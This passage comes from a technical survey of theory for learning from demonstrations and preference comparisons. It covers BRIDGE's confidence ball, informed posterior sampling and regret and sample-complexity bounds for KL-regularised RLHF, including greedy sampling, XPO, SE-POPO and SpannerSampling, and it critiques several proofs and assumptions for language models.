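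The full theorem in the appendix is weaker. Its logarithm contains a term of order $T/\sqrt{n\gamma_{\min}}$ instead of $T/n$, and it has an additional term of order $\sqrt T/n^{1/4}$. When there are already many demonstrations, halving this bound takes 16 times as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many for the main theorem. Part of the gap looks like an oversight, because the proof bounds the squared feature difference by the radius when it could use the squared radius. The rate should also be about $\sqrt{T\log(1+T/n)}$ in the appendix's version for known transition probabilities. Regret appears to grow only logarithmically with $T$ there because the proof drops an initial factor of $\sqrt T$.

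### Is it better than leaving the clone alone?

BRIDGE assumes that the expert is optimal, so a learner could play a policy cloned from the expert in every episode and never ask for preferences. If the expert is deterministic, the cloned policy loses on the order of $1/n$ per episode, or $T/n$ over $T$ episodes.

The table compares the two for 100 demonstrations, ignoring constants and the $\gamma_{\min}$ term. The last column uses BRIDGE's formula but with feature differences of order 1, as for a learner without demonstrations.

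| Rounds $T$ | Clone, $T/n$ | BRIDGE, $\sqrt{T\log(1+T/n)}$ | No demonstrations, $\sqrt{T\log(1+T)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 215 | 303 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3,035 | 3,717 |

When $T$ is smaller than $n$, BRIDGE's bound is about $T/\sqrt n$, which is worse than the clone's by a factor of $\sqrt n$. BRIDGE's bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds about $n^2\log n$. With 100 demonstrations, the bounds cross at about 65,000 rounds. By then the demonstrations hardly help BRIDGE, since they affect its bound only through a logarithm.

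BRIDGE probably does better than its bound suggests. If the transition probabilities are known, every policy in the ball disagrees with the expert in at most order $1/n$ of episodes, so the learner's regret is at most of order $T/n$ whichever of them it plays. Macuglia and colleagues miss this because their inequality bounds the feature difference using $D$, but for deterministic policies the difference is at most $2B D^2$. Even with this correction, the theory gives no reason to ask for preferences until $T$ is very large. For smaller $T$, copying the expert has at least as good a guarantee and needs no labels.

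This is a consequence of assuming an optimal expert, who makes no mistakes for preferences to correct.

### When the best policy is outside the ball

If the expert is not optimal, the ball still contains the expert's policy but may exclude the best one. Suppose BRIDGE used a policy class that allowed for randomness, with the expert who picks the right action 90% of the time at each step of the ten-step combination lock. The expert's distance from a policy that always opens the lock is 0.64. Once the radius falls below about 0.64, the learner can no longer choose any policy that always succeeds, however many comparisons it collects, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

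If the expert is suboptimal, more demonstrations make the ball more likely to exclude the best policy. With few demonstrations, the ball is large and probably includes the best policy, but it shrinks around the expert's policy as demonstrations accumulate. One could enlarge the radius by the distance between the expert's policy and the best one, but nobody knows that distance, and the radius would never fall below it. The expert's own policy stays in the ball, so excluding the best policy loses at most the difference between their values in each round, which is small if the expert is nearly optimal.

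### What the experiments tested

Macuglia and colleagues compared BRIDGE with behaviour cloning and with a purely online preference learner in four simulated environments, using the true reward to generate the preferences.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Candidate policies for BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP, five states | 2 | all 1,024 deterministic policies |
| Gridworld, a four-by-four grid | 10 | 500,000 random policies, of which the ball kept fewer than 50 |
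| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 20 | the clone and noisy copies of it |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 30 | the clone and noisy copies of it |

BRIDGE had the lowest cumulative regret in all four. However, "regret" here means the shortfall of the policy that an algorithm currently rated best, not of the two policies it played to get a comparison. The experiments therefore show that BRIDGE finds a good policy quickly, but they leave out the shortfall from exploring, which the theorem includes.

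The theorem's radius is also far too large to have produced these results. For StarMDP with two demonstrations and 95% confidence, the first of the three errors alone is about 7, and for Gridworld with ten demonstrations it is over 5. No two policies are more than 1 apart, so a ball of either size would contain every policy. Bringing the radius below 1 in StarMDP would take more than 100,000 demonstrations. The experiments must have used much smaller radii, for which the theorem's guarantee does not hold.

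Searching the policies is another obstacle. Calculating the distance between two deterministic policies takes only a few matrix multiplications, but there are $A^S$ such policies, which is over four billion for a grid of 16 squares with four actions, so the Gridworld experiment used a random sample. For the two robots, the learner chose among perturbed versions of the clone and compared average features instead of Hellinger distances. In each round, it paired the policy it currently rated best with a random one, which worked slightly better than picking the most uncertain pair.

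On Reacher, a larger radius made BRIDGE perform more like the online learner. Shrinking the radius reduced regret up to a point, but then the ball began to exclude near-optimal policies and regret rose again. Macuglia and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the demonstrations on Gridworld, replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the share of policies left in the ball.

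| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

When 20% of the expert's actions are random, even 1,000 demonstrations rule out almost no candidate policies. This failure is fairly safe, because a learner with a large ball of candidate policies is just an ordinary preference learner. An expert who always makes the same mistake is more dangerous, because the demonstrations would look as consistent as perfect ones and the ball would shrink just as fast, but around the wrong policy.

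The choice of features also made a large difference. On Reacher, both BRIDGE and the online learner did best with features designed to resemble the true reward. With generic features, such as the average state and action, they learned more slowly and ended up with worse policies. Reacher's reward includes a penalty on squared movements, which a weighted sum of those averages cannot express. Two policies that differ only in this penalty have the same feature values, so the learner cannot distinguish them even with more comparisons.

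### Weighing the expert's choices by competence

With the ball, every policy is either possible or ruled out. A Bayesian learner instead gives each possible reward function a probability, and lowers it when the expert's choices would be unlikely under that reward function. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this approach for bandits with $K$ actions and numerical rewards.

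Their expert has two parameters. The knowledgeability $\lambda$ determines how accurate the expert's beliefs are. If $\theta$ is the vector of true average rewards, the expert believes in a vector $\vartheta$, drawn from a normal distribution around $\theta$ with standard deviation $1/\lambda$ for each action. The deliberateness $\beta$ determines how consistently the expert acts on those beliefs:

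$$P(\text{expert picks } a) = \frac{e^{\beta \vartheta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta \vartheta_b}}$$

When $\beta = 0$, the expert acts at random. If two actions have average rewards that differ by 1 and the expert knows the rewards exactly, the expert picks the better action with probability $\sigma(\beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. A learner that initially treats each action as equally likely to be better should, after seeing one recorded choice, assign probability $\sigma(\beta)$ to the chosen action being better.

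The learner multiplies its prior by the probability of every recorded action and every recorded reward. It then uses Thompson sampling, which in each round draws one reward vector from the current posterior and plays the best action for that vector. Hao and colleagues call the combination informed Thompson sampling.

#### How a competent expert reduces regret

To analyse it, they consider the set $\mathcal{U}$ of actions that appear in the demonstrations. If $m$ is its expected size and $\epsilon$ bounds the probability that it lacks the best action, then regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

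$$\sqrt{T\, m\,\Big(\log m + \epsilon \log\frac{K}{\epsilon}\Big)} + C\,T\epsilon$$

where $C$ is the expected gap between the best and worst rewards. Without demonstrations, the corresponding bound is of order $\sqrt{TK\log K}$. If there are 100 actions and a competent expert uses only five of them, with a negligible chance of leaving out the best, the bound falls by a factor of about 7.6. If the expert always takes the single best action, $m = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, so the bound is zero.

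The last term is a reason not to restrict the learner to $\mathcal{U}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $K = 100$, $m = 5$ and a 1% chance of missing the best action, this term is about 610 using Hao and colleagues' value for $C$, while the first term is about 290. Informed Thompson sampling doesn't impose this restriction. $\mathcal{U}$ appears only in the proof, and the learner can still choose actions the expert never took.

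A perfect expert barely reduces the regret of the pooled learners described earlier, because they use recordings only as data about the environment. Modelling the expert's competence fixes this. Hao and colleagues found that a learner that wrongly assumed the expert acted at random reduced its regret only marginally, while one that modelled the expert's competence reduced it substantially. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) extends the idea to environments with many states. One of its tests is RiverSwim, in which a swimmer must move against a current through a chain of 25 states to reach a large reward. With the same demonstrations, regret was about 33,500 for a learner that treated them as ordinary transitions and 108 for one that modelled the expert's competence. The first learner also improved less as the expert became more deliberate.

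#### What happens if the learner overrates the expert

In the two-action example with a fully informed expert, each recorded choice shifts the log-odds by $\beta$ toward the chosen action. A learner that assumes twice the true $\beta$ therefore ends up with the square of the correct odds.

Overestimating $\lambda$ is worse, because all of an expert's recordings share the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 1 and the expert wrongly believes that the worse action is better by 1. About 8% of experts with this $\lambda$ are at least this wrong. With $\beta = 1$, the expert picks the worse action in about 73 of 100 recordings, or 46 more than the better action. A learner that assumes the expert has perfect knowledge then assigns odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1 that the worse action is better. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper's model, each reward the learner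 then sees shifts the log-odds back by 0.5 on average. Returning to even odds takes about 92 rounds, and with 1,000 recordings it would take over 900.

If the learner knows that $\lambda$ is 1, even infinitely many recordings from this expert give odds of only 2.7 to 1, which a few rewards can overturn. The overconfident learner eventually recovers because it never gives the truth a probability of zero, but a learner that has excluded the best policy from its ball does not recover.

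### Raters instead of demonstrators

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, replace the rewards with comparisons. The learner starts with $N$ pairs of trajectories that a rater has judged. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or the reward, and the trajectories may come from any source, so they need not be demonstrations. The rater has the same two parameters as the expert above, and prefers trajectory $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$ with probability

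$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\langle \phi(\tau_0) - \phi(\tau_1),\, \vartheta\rangle\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The multiplier $\beta$ controls how consistent the rater's judgements are, and $\vartheta$ allows the rater to be systematically wrong about what is good.

The algorithm, PSPL, builds a posterior over rewards and transitions from the existing comparisons. In each of $K$ further episodes, it draws two complete models from this posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks which trajectory was better. When the two models agree, their policies behave alike and comparing them reveals little. Most of the information therefore comes from comparisons where the posterior is still uncertain. After the last episode, the algorithm returns the best policy for the most probable model, and the analysis measures only that policy's shortfall.

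The bound on this shortfall is of order $\sqrt{\delta_2 S^2AH^3/K}$, where $\delta_2$ shrinks exponentially with the number $N$ of existing comparisons if the rater is competent. The bound as printed can't hold in general, because the formula for $\delta_2$ depends on $N$ and the rater's error rate but not on which trajectories the rater saw. Suppose there is one state with 100 actions, and a nearly perfect rater has made 200 comparisons, all between the same two actions. The bound is then practically zero after one more episode, although the learner has almost no data on the other 98 actions. Some coverage condition must be missing. The printed bound on the rater's error rate also falls as the rater becomes less knowledgeable, when it should rise.

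The experiments support the basic idea. On RiverSwim and a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, PSPL's regret fell as $\lambda$, $\beta$ or the number of existing comparisons rose. Exact posteriors are too hard to compute, so the practical version refits the model to randomly reweighted data and treats each fit as a draw from the posterior. It needs values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and Agnihotri and colleagues propose a way to estimate them. If there are several raters, each can have a separate $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

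### Was BRIDGE the first theory of its kind?

Macuglia and colleagues claim too much when they describe their work as the "first principled analysis" of cloning an expert and then fine-tuning on preferences. Two years earlier, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* had proved guarantees for combining a cloned policy with comparisons collected beforehand.

BRIDGE chooses its comparisons as it learns, and its theorem bounds regret, the reward lost during learning, whereas the 2023 result concerns the quality of the final policy. Hao and colleagues also bounded regret with expert data in 2023, but for numerical rewards. BRIDGE's bound appears to be the first for a learner that starts with unlabelled demonstrations and then selects its own comparisons.

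Macuglia and colleagues also contrast their result with that of Xie and colleagues, who found that, in the worst case, a reference policy gives no advantage over the better of two simple strategies. Macuglia and colleagues suggest that expert data does give an advantage when the feedback consists of preferences. But that advantage comes from assuming that the expert is optimal, a case the lower bound of Xie and colleagues excludes. A learner with numerical rewards would benefit from the same assumption.

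## The reference policy in bounds for online preference learning

BRIDGE keeps the learner near the expert by excluding every policy outside a ball. Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference policy, which is normally the model they fine-tuned on demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore affect both where learning starts and what counts as a good result. Theorists have proved bounds for this setting that differ widely in the effect of a poor reference, from hardly mattering to making learning impractically slow.

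### The regularised problem and its solution

In a KL-regularised preference bandit, each round starts with a prompt $x$. The learner produces two responses, and a rater picks one of them with the Bradley-Terry probability for an unknown reward $r(x,y)$. The learner tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

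This KL divergence averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the learner's own responses. A large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/\eta$.) The best policy has a closed form, called the Gibbs policy:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y')}$$

It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

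Suppose a correct response has reward 1, any other response has reward 0, and the reference policy is correct 1% of the time. The Gibbs policy is correct 2.7% of the time if $\eta = 1$, 60% if $\eta = 5$ and 99.6% if $\eta = 10$. A response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero under the Gibbs policy.

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{\eta r}$ lies between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so does $Z$. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out, this limits how far the best policy can be from the reference:

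$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le e^{\eta}$$

The same limits hold for the Gibbs policy of any candidate reward function, so whichever candidate is true, the reference gives each response at least $e^{-\eta}$ times the probability that the best policy gives it. Without the penalty, the best policy can be deterministic, and the ratio of its probability for a response to the reference's has no upper limit.

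In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, and adopts the Gibbs policy for that estimate. Researchers call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its estimate directly, without adding a bonus for unfamiliar responses.

Wu and colleagues prove that this algorithm's regret, meaning its shortfall in $J$ rather than in plain reward, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. One reason is that the loss depends on the square of the error in the estimated reward. A small error moves the policy slightly away from the maximum of $J$, where $J$ is nearly flat. For two equally good responses that the reference gives equally often, with $\eta = 1$, misjudging the difference in their rewards by 0.2 lowers $J$ by about 0.005, and misjudging it by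 0.1 lowers $J$ by about 0.00125. A learner without the penalty always plays the response with the higher estimate, so if it picks the wrong one and the rewards differ by 0.1, it loses the full 0.1. Over the rounds, the errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ and add up to about $\sqrt T$, while their squares shrink like $1/t$ and add up to about $\log T$.

The limits on the ratio also imply that the probabilities any two Gibbs policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. An estimate that is accurate on data from earlier policies is therefore also accurate on the next policy's responses, up to that factor.

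The original bound also contained the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a new response can surprise a learner whose estimate fits everything it has seen. This number can be very large for rich classes of reward functions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the true reward, they prove that

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim \eta\, e^{2\eta}\, \log T\, \log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta}$$

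Their proof averages over earlier rounds. Each of the $t-1$ earlier policies covers the next one to within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, so the expected squared error in round $t$ is at most of order $e^{2\eta}/t$, up to logarithmic factors. They also extend the result to raters whose preferences fit no reward function, such as a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The exponential factor is then $e^{3\eta}$.

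An optimistic learner, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, has regret of order $\eta d$ or $\sqrt{dT}$, whichever is smaller, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. The greedy bound is therefore better if $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is below $d$. For 10,000 rounds, $d$ must exceed about 68 if $\eta = 1$, about 3,700 if $\eta = 3$ and over 4 billion if $\eta = 10$. In a small simulation with numerical rewards, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism for small and moderate $\eta$, but higher regret once $\eta$ was large. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism even at $\eta = 1$, so the comparison also depends on details such as the size of the bonus.

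Both bounds assume that the learner's class contains the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for numerical rewards. Its regret bound includes an extra term for the approximation error, but the learner must know the size of that error in advance to set its bonus.

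### The exponential factor at realistic settings

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of $1/\eta$ for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons. These values put $\eta$ between 50 and 100. Even if rewards had a range of only 1, the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ would be about $10^{45}$ at $\eta = 50$. Regret is at most a small multiple of $T$, so the greedy bound gives no information about any feasible training run.

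The exponential growth is partly real. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) studies online direct preference optimisation, which draws both responses from the current policy and refits the policy to all the comparisons. The paper proves that, even with only two possible responses, some reference policies keep this method at least $1/8$ below the best value of $J$ for the first $\tfrac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds, with constant probability. At $\eta = 100$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy gives the better response so rarely that the learner never tries it in that time. Greedy sampling also relies on chance to produce such a response, so it is likely to have the same problem.

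### Paying for the reference's coverage in labels

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, leave the exploration to the reference and ask what this costs. Their learner first collects $m$ comparisons between responses from the reference and computes the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward. It then uses that policy to collect $n$ more comparisons, refits the reward and returns the new Gibbs policy. If rewards have range $R$, the learner comes within order $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $J$ with

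$$m \approx \eta^2 D^2 e^{R} \log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}, \qquad n \approx \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, e^{R} \log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}$$

The coefficient $D^2$ is a worst-case version of the coverage measure $D^2$ defined earlier. It takes the largest value over all responses instead of averaging over the target policy's responses. (The definition also allows for a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt.)

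Coverage affects only $m$, the size of the first batch, which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The first batch has to reduce the error in the estimated reward below $1/\eta$ for every response. An error that small changes $e^{\eta r}$ by at most a factor of $e$, and the resulting policy covers the final policy to within a factor of $e^4$, so the learner samples from a policy with good coverage from then on. If $\eta = 10$, $D^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two batches are about 100,000 and 10,000 comparisons, ignoring $e^R$, constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under a weaker condition, which limits the density ratio only for policies near the reference. In that bound the coverage coefficient multiplies $\eta/\varepsilon$, so a coefficient of 1,000 would require 10 million comparisons.

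For some problems, no algorithm can do much better than the second batch. Zhao and colleagues show that even when the reference has good coverage, the learner may need on the order of $\min\{\eta/\varepsilon,\ 1/\varepsilon^2\}$ comparisons, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the class. The penalty therefore speeds up learning only if the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/\eta$.

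A better imitation of the expert can make $D^2$ worse. If the reward of each response gives no information about the others, $D^2$ is about 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct response from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and lowers that of a rude one from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$. Then $D^2$ rises from a million to a billion, because the theorem requires enough data to rule out the possibility that the rude response is excellent. A learner that inferred from the demonstrations that the rude response is not excellent would not need those data.

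### Exploring beyond the reference

Xie and colleagues avoid this cost by giving the learner a reason to try responses that the reference rarely gives. Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference, and asks which is better. If $y_i^+$ is the preferred response in round $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other, the next policy minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

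The second sum is the ordinary loss for direct preference optimisation. It treats $\frac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the policy's implied estimate of the reward, which the Gibbs formula justifies up to a constant for each prompt. The first sum, weighted by $\alpha$, favours policies that give less probability to the reference's responses. By the Gibbs formula, such a policy implies a larger $Z$, and $\frac1\eta\log Z$ is the highest value of the regularised objective that the implied rewards allow. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore picks one that implies there are better responses than the reference's. If this is wrong, the next comparisons will correct it.

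For a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the best policy, and ignoring logarithms of $T$, Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ comparisons

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{best}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}, \qquad C_{\text{best}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

This assumes that the rewards implied by the policies in $\Pi$ have a range of order $R$. The coefficient $C_{\text{best}}$, called coverability, measures coverage by the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ instead of by the reference. With only two responses, $C_{\text{best}}$ is at most 2, however bad the reference is. The bound has no factor of $e^\eta$, so it still holds when the penalty is weak.

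Coverability can also be very large. If the class contains a separate policy for every sequence of actions in the ten-step lock, $C_{\text{best}}$ is about a million. XPO removes the dependence on the reference, but it still needs a class whose good policies are similar to one another.

### Comparing against a weak opponent

Unlike $e^{2\eta}$, the factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's bound comes from the flat part of the Bradley-Terry curve, as in the bound of Chang and colleagues for resets. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 10 and 8, and the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0. The candidates beat the reference's response in 99.995% and 99.97% of comparisons, so telling them apart this way takes a great many labels. Comparing them directly takes far fewer, because the better one wins 88% of the time.

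Li and Yan use an example of this kind to prove that sampling one response from the reference, as XPO does, can waste labels. The reference almost always gives a bad response, and gives each of two better ones with probability $1/\kappa$. With probability at least $1/64$, the learner loses at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round $\min\{\kappa,\ e^{R}/2\}$, which is round 10,000 for $R = 10$ and $\kappa = 10{,}000$. They also show that drawing both responses from an optimistic policy can fail, because the policy may keep comparing two responses with each other and never with the best one.

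Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, solve the problem by improving the opponent. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about $R$ stages. In each stage it keeps the opponent fixed and learns a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would. That policy becomes the next opponent. A policy that wins clearly more than half of its comparisons must have a higher reward than its opponent, so every stage makes progress until the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy. Near that point, differences in reward show up clearly in the win rate. The number of comparisons is of order

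$$\frac{d\,R^7 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For $R = 10$, $R^7$ is 10 million, whereas XPO's bound implies a factor of at least $e^{4R}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. The result for SE-POPO assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features (though Chen and colleagues extend it to other classes), that the penalty is very weak, and that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is moderate. The reference then affects the bound only through that divergence divided by $\eta$.

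Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model to label the comparisons. After three iterations, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for direct preference optimisation without a bonus. When one response in each pair came from the initial model instead of the current one, the win rate on another set of prompts fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. The source of that response therefore mattered at least as much as the exploration bonus, although both effects were small.

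Li and Yan instead compare responses from two successive policies. For $A$ possible responses and no prompts, their regret bound is polynomial in $A$ and $R$ and grows like $\kappa^{1/\eta}\,T^{(1+1/\eta)/(2+1/\eta)}$. The factor $\kappa$ limits how much more probability the reference can give to a response than to one that people strongly prefer. Li and Yan expect it to be moderate because the reference comes from fine-tuning on human demonstrations. With $\eta = 50$, even $\kappa = 10^6$ multiplies the bound by only about 1.3, and the exponent of $T$ is about 0.505. But a bound polynomial in the number of responses is of little use for text, where that number is enormous.

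### Few labels, but many samples

The label counts for XPO and SE-POPO don't measure computation. XPO's objective is non-convex, and nobody knows how to minimise it efficiently even for simple classes of policies. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster and colleagues therefore count labels and computation separately. They study models whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference, are linear in $d$ known features, as in a language model where only the last layer changes. The learner can access the model only by drawing responses from it.

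Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any successful algorithm must draw at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{\eta R}\right\}$$

responses, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest ratio between the best policy and the reference. There are too many possible responses to list, so the learner can find a rare good one only by drawing it. This holds even if the learner can sample from every policy in the class, and even for problems where about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels would be enough.

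Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. The number of labels it needs is polynomial in $d$, $\eta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on coverage. The number of responses it draws is polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$ and the number of labels. The algorithm draws many responses from the reference to narrow the search, then gets labels for only a few. Foster and colleagues set up the problem with numerical rewards, but the algorithm also works with comparisons.

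They also prove that changing the training objective, as XPO does, can't achieve this. An algorithm that explores only with policies from the class cannot both use few labels and run fast, even if running time polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$ counts as fast. With an additional assumption about the features, exploring one token at a time replaces the ratio for whole responses with the ratio for single tokens. In the earlier example of a 100-token response, this lowers the ratio from about 13,800 to 1.1.

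The number of labels therefore doesn't have to depend on coverage, but in general the amount of computation does. That is a good trade for a developer who pays people to compare responses. When a program checks the answers, labels are nearly free, and generating samples may be the main expense.

### Fine-tuning also changes the objective

None of these bounds compares learning before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The two reference policies each define their own $J$ and their own best policy, so putting them into the same formula does not give a valid comparison.

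Suppose the correct response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the probability of the correct response is $10^{-6}$ under a pretrained model and $10^{-2}$ after fine-tuning. With $\eta = 5$ and the pretrained model as the reference, the best regularised policy is correct only 0.015% of the time. A learner that returns the pretrained model unchanged therefore has a regularised regret, meaning its shortfall from the best value of $J$, of only about 0.00003. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, a learner that returns that model unchanged has a regularised regret of about 0.17. This is about 6,000 times as large, even though the second learner is correct 10,000 times as often.

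A fair comparison has to use plain reward. Suppose an expert policy $\pi^E$ has the highest possible value, and a learner's policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $J$. The expert's own $J$ cannot exceed that best value, and the penalty on $\hat\pi$ cannot be negative, so

$$V(\pi^E) - V(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\eta}$$

If the expert is not optimal, the loss relative to the best policy also includes the gap between the expert and that policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the resulting three-term decomposition for a cloned reference.

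Demonstrations affect the bound through the KL term, which fine-tuning reduces. In the example, the expert always gives the correct response, so the divergence is $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of that response. Fine-tuning raises the response's probability 10,000-fold, but the divergence only falls from 13.8 to 4.6, which reduces the penalty threefold. For a penalty of 0.1, $\eta$ has to be 138 before fine-tuning and 46 afterwards.

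In this example the smaller $\eta$ reduces $e^\eta$ from $10^{60}$ to $10^{20}$, but the greedy bound contains the square of $e^\eta$ and is still too large to be useful. The conversion is cautious, however, and the Gibbs formula gives an exact answer when rewards are 0 or 1. The best regularised policy is already correct 90% of the time with $\eta = 16$ before fine-tuning and $\eta = 6.8$ afterwards. Even with these values, the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{15}$ before fine-tuning and 5 million afterwards. By comparison, drawing from the reference produces a correct response after about a million attempts before fine-tuning and about 100 afterwards, although recognising it from noisy comparisons takes further labels.

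The conversion also removes much of the benefit of regularisation. Keeping the penalty below $\varepsilon$ requires an $\eta$ of at least $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\varepsilon$. The second batch in Zhao and colleagues' method is of order $\eta/\varepsilon$, so it becomes of order $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\varepsilon^2$, which is the usual rate for learning without a penalty multiplied by the divergence. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, reducing the divergence from about 13.8 to 4.6 reduces this batch from about 1,380 comparisons to 460.

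The table shows how fine-tuning changes the main factor in each bound if the penalty stays at 0.1. It treats all incorrect responses as a single response and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Factor | Before: probability $10^{-6}$, $\eta = 138$ | After: probability $10^{-2}$, $\eta = 46$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, regret of greedy sampling | $\eta e^{2\eta}$ | about $10^{122}$ | about $5\times10^{41}$ |
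| Zhao and colleagues, comparisons in the first batch | $\eta^2D^2$ | about 19 billion | about 210,000 |
| Xie and colleagues, comparisons for XPO | $C_{\text{best}}$ | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Foster and colleagues, minimum number of samples | $\min\{C_{\text{cov}}, e^{\eta R}\}$ | about 1 million | about 100 |

The demonstrations thus save a great many labels when the learner relies on the reference policy to explore, but mainly save computation when the learner explores deliberately.

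Fine-tuning can also make the reference worse. If the demonstrations favour a different kind of answer and fine-tuning on them lowers the probability of the correct response to $10^{-9}$, the divergence rises to 20.7. The required $\eta$ is then 207, and finding the response takes about a billion samples. In this example the learner should no longer match the expert who gave the demonstrations, so the loss on the demonstrations can fall while the reference gets worse.

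## Which assumptions hold when the learner is a language model

The bounds in the earlier sections depend on assumptions about the environment, the learner and the people who supply the data. Some of these assumptions hold when the learner is a language model, and others are clearly violated.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows the transitions and can start from any state | resets to recorded states | yes for a single response, no when a user or website replies |
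| There are few enough states to learn about each one separately | tabular bounds for cloning, pooled data and BRIDGE | no |
| The learner can represent the expert's policy | bounds for cloning, coverage and PrefixRL | often doubtful |
| Every episode is a fresh, independent draw | nearly all | no, training reuses prompts |
| The expert and the judge want the same thing | BRIDGE | hardly tested |
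| Comparisons carry information | bounds for preference learning | only if the responses differ enough |
| The cloned policy is as varied as the expert | online learning that starts from a clone | often not |

Most of the evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems or simulated purchases, so it is only indirect evidence about learning from human preferences.

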